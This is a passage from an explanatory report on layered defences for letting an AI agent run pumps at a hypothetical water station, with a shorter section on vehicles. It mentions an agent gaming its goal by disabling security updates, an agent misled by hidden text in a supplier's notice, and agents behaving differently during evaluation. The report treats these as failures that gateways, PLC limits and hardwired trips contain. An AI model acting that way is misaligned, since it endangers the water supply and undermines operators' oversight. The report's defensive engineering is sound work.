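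It also takes skills that staff may have lost through relying on AI. In the SANS survey, 68 per cent said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe risk. SANS recommends testing the fallback at least once a year with the operators who would have to run it. Leaders require plant managers and frontline staff to take part in only 58 per cent of discussion-based exercises, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security.

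Practice on the real equipment is harder to arrange. The security consultant John Strand told The IT Nerd that taking some old systems offline could disrupt power, water or healthcare. A water utility could start with one pumping station at a quiet time of day and keep someone at the SCADA screen ready to take back control.

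## A layered defence worked through for a pumping station

An owner can combine protections from all five views because they act at different points between the agent and the pump. The water pumping station described here is hypothetical, and its numbers only illustrate how the layers fit together.

A small utility pumps drinking water from an underground reservoir into a water tower beside the station. Its three identical pumps each deliver 200 cubic metres an hour and use 47 kilowatts. One old PLC controls them over plain Modbus. The tower has a floor area of 300 square metres and overflows at 4.5 metres.

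The utility wants an agent to run the pumps when electricity is cheap. If the level may vary between 2.0 and 4.0 metres, the tower can store 600 cubic metres, which is three hours' work for one pump. Moving those three hours from a daytime price of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to a night price of 10 cents saves

3 × 47 × $0.15 = $21 a day

or about $7,700 a year. CISA's guidance on AI in OT advises owners to check whether an established technology would do the job. With only two prices, a timer would capture most of the saving. Suppose, then, that the price changes every hour and a timer can't keep up.

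The agent's goal also needs care. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may find unintended shortcuts, such as disabling security updates to maximise a system's uptime. An agent told only to save money might leave the tower at 2.0 metres whenever electricity was expensive. The utility therefore has to choose limits that would be acceptable even if the agent reached them every day. Daytime demand of 120 cubic metres an hour lowers the level by 0.4 metres an hour, so 2.0 metres of water lasts five hours. Raising the lower limit to 2.5 metres would add an hour and a quarter of reserve but cut the yearly saving to about $5,800.

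### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is a family of security standards for industrial control systems. One part, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), defines a zone as a set of assets grouped by risk, function, location or a similar criterion, and a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. Every asset must belong to a zone or a conduit, so the owner also has to account for equipment such as an old modem left behind by a contractor.

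ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry alliance's overview, lists the kinds of equipment that the standard requires or recommends separating: business systems, safety equipment, temporarily connected devices, wireless devices and devices connected through external networks. The station could separate them as follows.

| Zone | What it contains | Permitted connections |
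|---|---|---|
| Office | The agent and the business computers | The buffer zone |
| Buffer (DMZ) | A copy of the readings, the gateway, and a login computer for remote users | The office, outside users and the control zone, through firewalls |
| Control | The SCADA computer, the archive and the PLC | The buffer zone |
| Safety | Float switches, a pressure switch and relays | No network connection |
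| Visitors | Contractors' laptops | The login computer, during agreed work only |
| Radio | A flow meter in the town | The SCADA computer, for one reading |

ISAGCA explains that when a zone's firewall closes and isolates the zone, the safety functions, process control, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment must keep working. The utility can test this by unplugging the cable between the control and buffer zones. The pumps should keep running and the SCADA screen should still work.

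The standards also set a target security level for each zone, from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it should withstand. Level 2 assumes an attacker with few resources and generic skills, and level 3 assumes one with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. AI models now supply some of that knowledge to people who lack it, so a small utility has reason to aim for level 3 in the control zone. CISA's buyers' guide also aligns with level 3. The old PLC can't reach that level by itself because it doesn't authenticate anything. The standards allow owners of such old equipment to compensate with other measures around it.

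### Where each protection goes

From the agent to the pump, the utility installs six protections:

- The archive pushes a copy of the levels, flows and pump states into the buffer zone every minute. The agent reads the copy and never queries the control zone.
- The gateway offers the agent two operations, "run 0, 1 or 2 pumps for the next hour" and "return to the fixed program". It refuses a request if the tower would leave the range of 2.0 to 4.0 metres within that hour.
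- A signed tunnel leads from the gateway to a small security device in the PLC's locked cabinet. This device is the only thing plugged into the PLC's network port, so commands from the SCADA computer also pass through it, under a separate key. The gateway's key permits writes to a single memory cell.
- The PLC's program ignores any number above two in that cell and waits 30 minutes between starts of the same pump. It starts a pump if the level falls below 1.8 metres and stops them all at 4.1. When the agent's hour is over, it returns to its fixed program.
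- Hardwired trips cut the power to the motors if the tower reaches 4.3 metres, the reservoir runs low or the pressure in the outlet pipe gets too high.
- A switch on the station wall disconnects the tunnel from the gateway. Through a separate wire, it also makes the PLC return to its fixed program.

CISA's guide to zero trust in OT, published with other US departments in April 2026, supports much of this. It recommends separate safety systems and read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. It also treats emergency access as essential, so the station keeps a hand control for each pump, which works without a login.

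NCSC would object to two parts of the design. It advises owners not to give business and analytics systems direct control of OT, and this design lets an agent in the office zone run pumps, although through a gateway. An owner who follows that advice strictly would give the agent only the copy of the readings. NCSC also advises against using obsolete devices, such as this PLC, to implement security controls. The PLC's limits are still worth having because they take only a few lines of code and catch ordinary mistakes, but the trips must be able to prevent an overflow even if someone has rewritten the PLC's program.

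### A good command

The price of electricity drops at 11 pm. The agent reads in the copy that the water level in the tower is 2.6 metres, and asks the gateway to run two pumps for an hour.

The gateway confirms that the request comes from the agent, that the agent still has permission, and that the latest reading is less than two minutes old. The town uses about 60 cubic metres an hour at night, so the gateway expects the level to rise by

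(400 − 60) ÷ 300 = 1.13 metres

to 3.73 metres at midnight. That is within the range. An operator approved the range and the agent's working hours that morning, so nobody has to approve this command separately. The gateway logs the request under the agent's own identity, signs the command and sends it through the tunnel.

The security device in the PLC's cabinet checks the signature and the message counter, and confirms that the gateway's key is authorised for the memory cell. It then passes the number 2 to the PLC as an ordinary Modbus message. The PLC checks that both pumps have been off for more than 30 minutes, then starts them one after the other. The wall switch is in its normal position, and no trips activate. A minute later the new pump states appear in the copy, and the gateway compares them with the command it sent.

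The permission to run two pumps expires at midnight. The gateway will then reject any request from the agent to keep pumping, because even one pump would raise the level to 4.20 metres by 1 am.

### Five failures

Suppose things go wrong in five different ways. An infected laptop on the control network sends the PLC a forged command. Text hidden in an electricity supplier's notice leads the agent to keep the pumps off all day. On another evening, the agent mistakenly uses a three-hour-old reading of 2.6 metres when the tower is already at 3.6 metres. An intruder takes over the gateway and its key. Finally, a digger cuts the cable between the office and the station.

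| Failure | What stops it | What gets through if that layer fails | What limits the damage then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message from inside the plant | The security device rejects the unsigned message | The intruder can start and stop the pumps | The PLC's limits, then the trips |
| Misled agent | The gateway refuses to keep the pumps off once the level is below 2.4 metres | The tower drains below its normal range | The PLC starts a pump at 1.8 metres |
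| Honest error | The gateway refuses, because a current reading predicts 4.73 metres | Two pumps fill the tower too far | The PLC stops them at 4.1 metres, or the float switch at 4.3 |
| Compromised gateway | The security device permits writes to one cell only | The intruder can change other settings, such as the PLC's stop level | The trips |
| Lost connection | The agent's last command lapses after an hour | The last command stays in force | The PLC's level limits, then the wall switch |

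Some harm is possible even when every layer works. The misled agent can pump at expensive times, which might cost the utility tens of dollars a day. An intruder with the gateway's key can switch the agent's cell between 0 and 2 all day. With a 30-minute wait between starts, each pump could start 48 times a day, and frequent starts wear out large motors. The utility could limit the agent to eight starts per pump per day, as long as the limit doesn't block the PLC's own start at 1.8 metres.

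The PLC appears in every row except the one for the compromised gateway, so the PLC is the weakest point of the design. If an intruder rewrites its program, the trips will still prevent an overflow, but they can only stop pumps, so they can't keep the town supplied. The utility therefore adds another float switch at 1.7 metres, wired to a telephone dialler that doesn't depend on the network. When the dialler calls, staff have a little over four hours to drive to the station and start a pump by hand. Much of this protection depends on the size of the tower, so a station that pumped straight into the pipes would need a different design.

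A forged message can also come from the SCADA computer, and the security device would let it through because that computer holds a valid key. Stuxnet's changes at Natanz likewise came from a permitted computer. ISAGCA advises paying special attention to any single weakness that could open several layers at once. If the firewall, the gateway and the security device shared an administrator password, an intruder who learned it could get past all three.

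None of the six layers protects a technician whose hands are inside pump 2 if the PLC starts it. The technician still has to turn off the pump's power switch and padlock it in the off position before starting work.

### An order of work for a small utility

Few small utilities could pay for all of this at once. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* presents NCSC's principles to water utilities as goals rather than minimum requirements. In its zero trust guidance, CISA advises owners to spend limited resources first on the most likely and most harmful risks. The guidance gives reasons for each measure but no complete ranking, so the order below is partly a matter of judgement.

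1. Make an inventory. CISA starts here, because an owner can't separate or protect equipment that nobody has listed. At one station this may take a day with a notebook. Ordinary network scans are risky, since they can knock old devices offline. NCSC adds that network diagrams may omit an unsecured radio link, although it is part of the network's edge.
2. Save the PLC's program and test the trips. CISA puts safety and continued operation above everything else, and this step costs mainly staff time. The backup should include start-up values and the list of inputs and outputs. The utility also needs a licensed copy of the engineering software on site, or it may be unable to load the backup.
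3. Install the firewalls and the login computer for remote users. A firewall protects a whole zone at once, and CISA calls remote access a major weakness in OT. It strongly recommends such a login computer, known as a jump host, because it adds user logins to a network whose devices have none.
4. Push the readings out and let the agent advise. An operator enters its schedule each morning. CISA prefers data to flow outwards, and the agent needs no way in.
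5. Install the security device and the signed tunnel. CISA recommends tunnels for old equipment like this PLC, and with only one PLC to protect, the utility needs only one device.
6. Connect the gateway and give the agent its first permission.

The first three steps are worthwhile even if the utility never uses an agent, because they protect against the outsiders who have caused the known damage. The fourth may capture most of the saving if the supplier publishes its hourly prices a day ahead. If direct control would save another $1,500 a year and the last two steps would cost $10,000, they would take almost seven years to pay for themselves, without counting maintenance. A utility with little money could sensibly stop after the fourth step and buy a PLC with secure communication when the old one is due for replacement. CISA expects much of the improvement in OT to come from such purchases.

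The utility also has to decide in advance who may disconnect which systems. CISA wants incident plans to name the people with authority to isolate systems, and recommends testing the plans at least once a year. At this station, any operator may turn the wall switch without asking, because the station then pumps as it did before the agent was installed. The duty manager decides whether to shut down the whole station. CISA suggests a shutdown if intruders reach a safety network, but an owner might keep operating if the intruders had reached only a disconnected engineering workstation.

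### Testing on simulated and spare equipment

CISA's guidance on AI in OT recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic non-production equipment, and only then in the plant. Early tests can be crude, which makes them quick to repeat.

A simple simulation of this station needs little more than the level calculation used above. The utility can run it on a year of recorded demand and prices. An agent that decides once an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, so at ten seconds per decision, simulating the year takes about a day. A typical year may not include a burst main or a large fire, so operators should add the worst days they remember. CISA notes that data on rare, safety-related situations is hard to collect and that filling the gap takes operators' knowledge.

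The next test uses a spare PLC of the same model on a bench, with the real gateway and security device, and lamps in place of pumps. Engineers deliberately cause each of the five failures by sending an unsigned message, planting text in a notice, feeding the agent an old reading, misusing the gateway's key and pulling out the cable. Then they disable the layer that stopped each failure and check that the next layer stops it. The spare PLC can also serve as standby equipment, which CISA recommends keeping so that staff can swap it in quickly during an outage.

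A good result on the bench may not carry over to the station. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. After the utility connects the agent to the station, the gateway should spend some weeks logging which requests it would allow or refuse, without forwarding any commands. If it would have refused far more requests than it did on the bench, the utility needs to find out why before the agent runs a pump.

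### Widening the agent's permissions

At first the agent might control one pump, and only while someone is at the station. The utility could allow two pumps, and later night-time operation, when all of these conditions hold:

- For three months, neither the PLC's limits nor a trip has had to correct one of the agent's commands.
- The model and the gateway's rules have stayed the same during that time.
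- Staff have tested the trips and the wall switch, and have run the station for a full day without the agent.
- Engineers have looked for new hazards that the wider permission would create.

At one command an hour, the agent sends about 2,160 commands in 90 days. Even if none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous commands could be as high as 3 in 2,160 (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit), or about one a month. A clean three-month record can justify giving the agent more to do within the existing limits, but not removing a trip.

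The utility also has to be able to reduce the agent's permissions after expanding them. CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI. The utility might set the threshold at one command caught by a trip, after which the agent only gives advice until engineers understand the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an intruder can exploit a permission that a system checks only at start-up. The gateway therefore checks the agent's permission at every request, so a withdrawal takes effect immediately.

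### Vehicles and mobile robots

A delivery vehicle or mobile robot has no station wall around it and depends on wireless links. NCSC points out that a wireless network doesn't end at the edge of a site, so fences and locked doors can't protect it. The zones therefore have to be inside the machine. In a vehicle, the unit that communicates with the outside world belongs in one zone, the driving computer in another, and the brakes and steering in a third, with every message between zones checked. A car in a public car park has no locked cabinet around its wiring, as the London thefts showed, so messages to the brakes need a signature that the brake controller checks itself.

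A lost connection is an incident at the pumping station, but a vehicle may lose its connection in every tunnel, so the gateway and its limits have to be on board. An agent in a data centre can choose the destination, while an onboard computer decides whether each movement is permitted.

The trips change most. Cutting the power makes a pump safe, and a slow warehouse robot on wheels can often stop just as simply. At 2 metres a second, decelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it stops within one second and one metre. A van travelling at 90 kilometres an hour and braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 10 seconds and 125 metres, and it should also leave the traffic lane. To reach a safe state, it needs working brakes, steering, sensors and power throughout the manoeuvre. A float switch can't control that manoeuvre, so the vehicle needs a safety controller, as in the Simplex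 design, with its own power supply and sensors that the agent can't alter. The controller must take over early enough to leave those 10 seconds for braking.

In a moving vehicle, the local switch should start the same manoeuvre. If it cut the power, anyone who could reach it or forge its signal could cause a crash. A small robot halfway across a street should probably finish crossing before it stops, so even a simple stop button needs a rule that takes the robot's location into account.

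Vehicles do have the advantage that their components can more easily detect messages that make no sense. CISA's buyers' guide recommends components that can ignore commands that don't fit the current situation, and gives the example of a new engine appearing on the network while the vehicle is in operation. The guide also describes a freight railway practice that would suit vehicles well. To change safety-critical signalling logic, an engineer commonly has to enter a password and a changing code, and press a button on the trackside controller. Similarly, a vehicle could accept wider permissions for its agent only when it is parked and somebody presses a button inside it.
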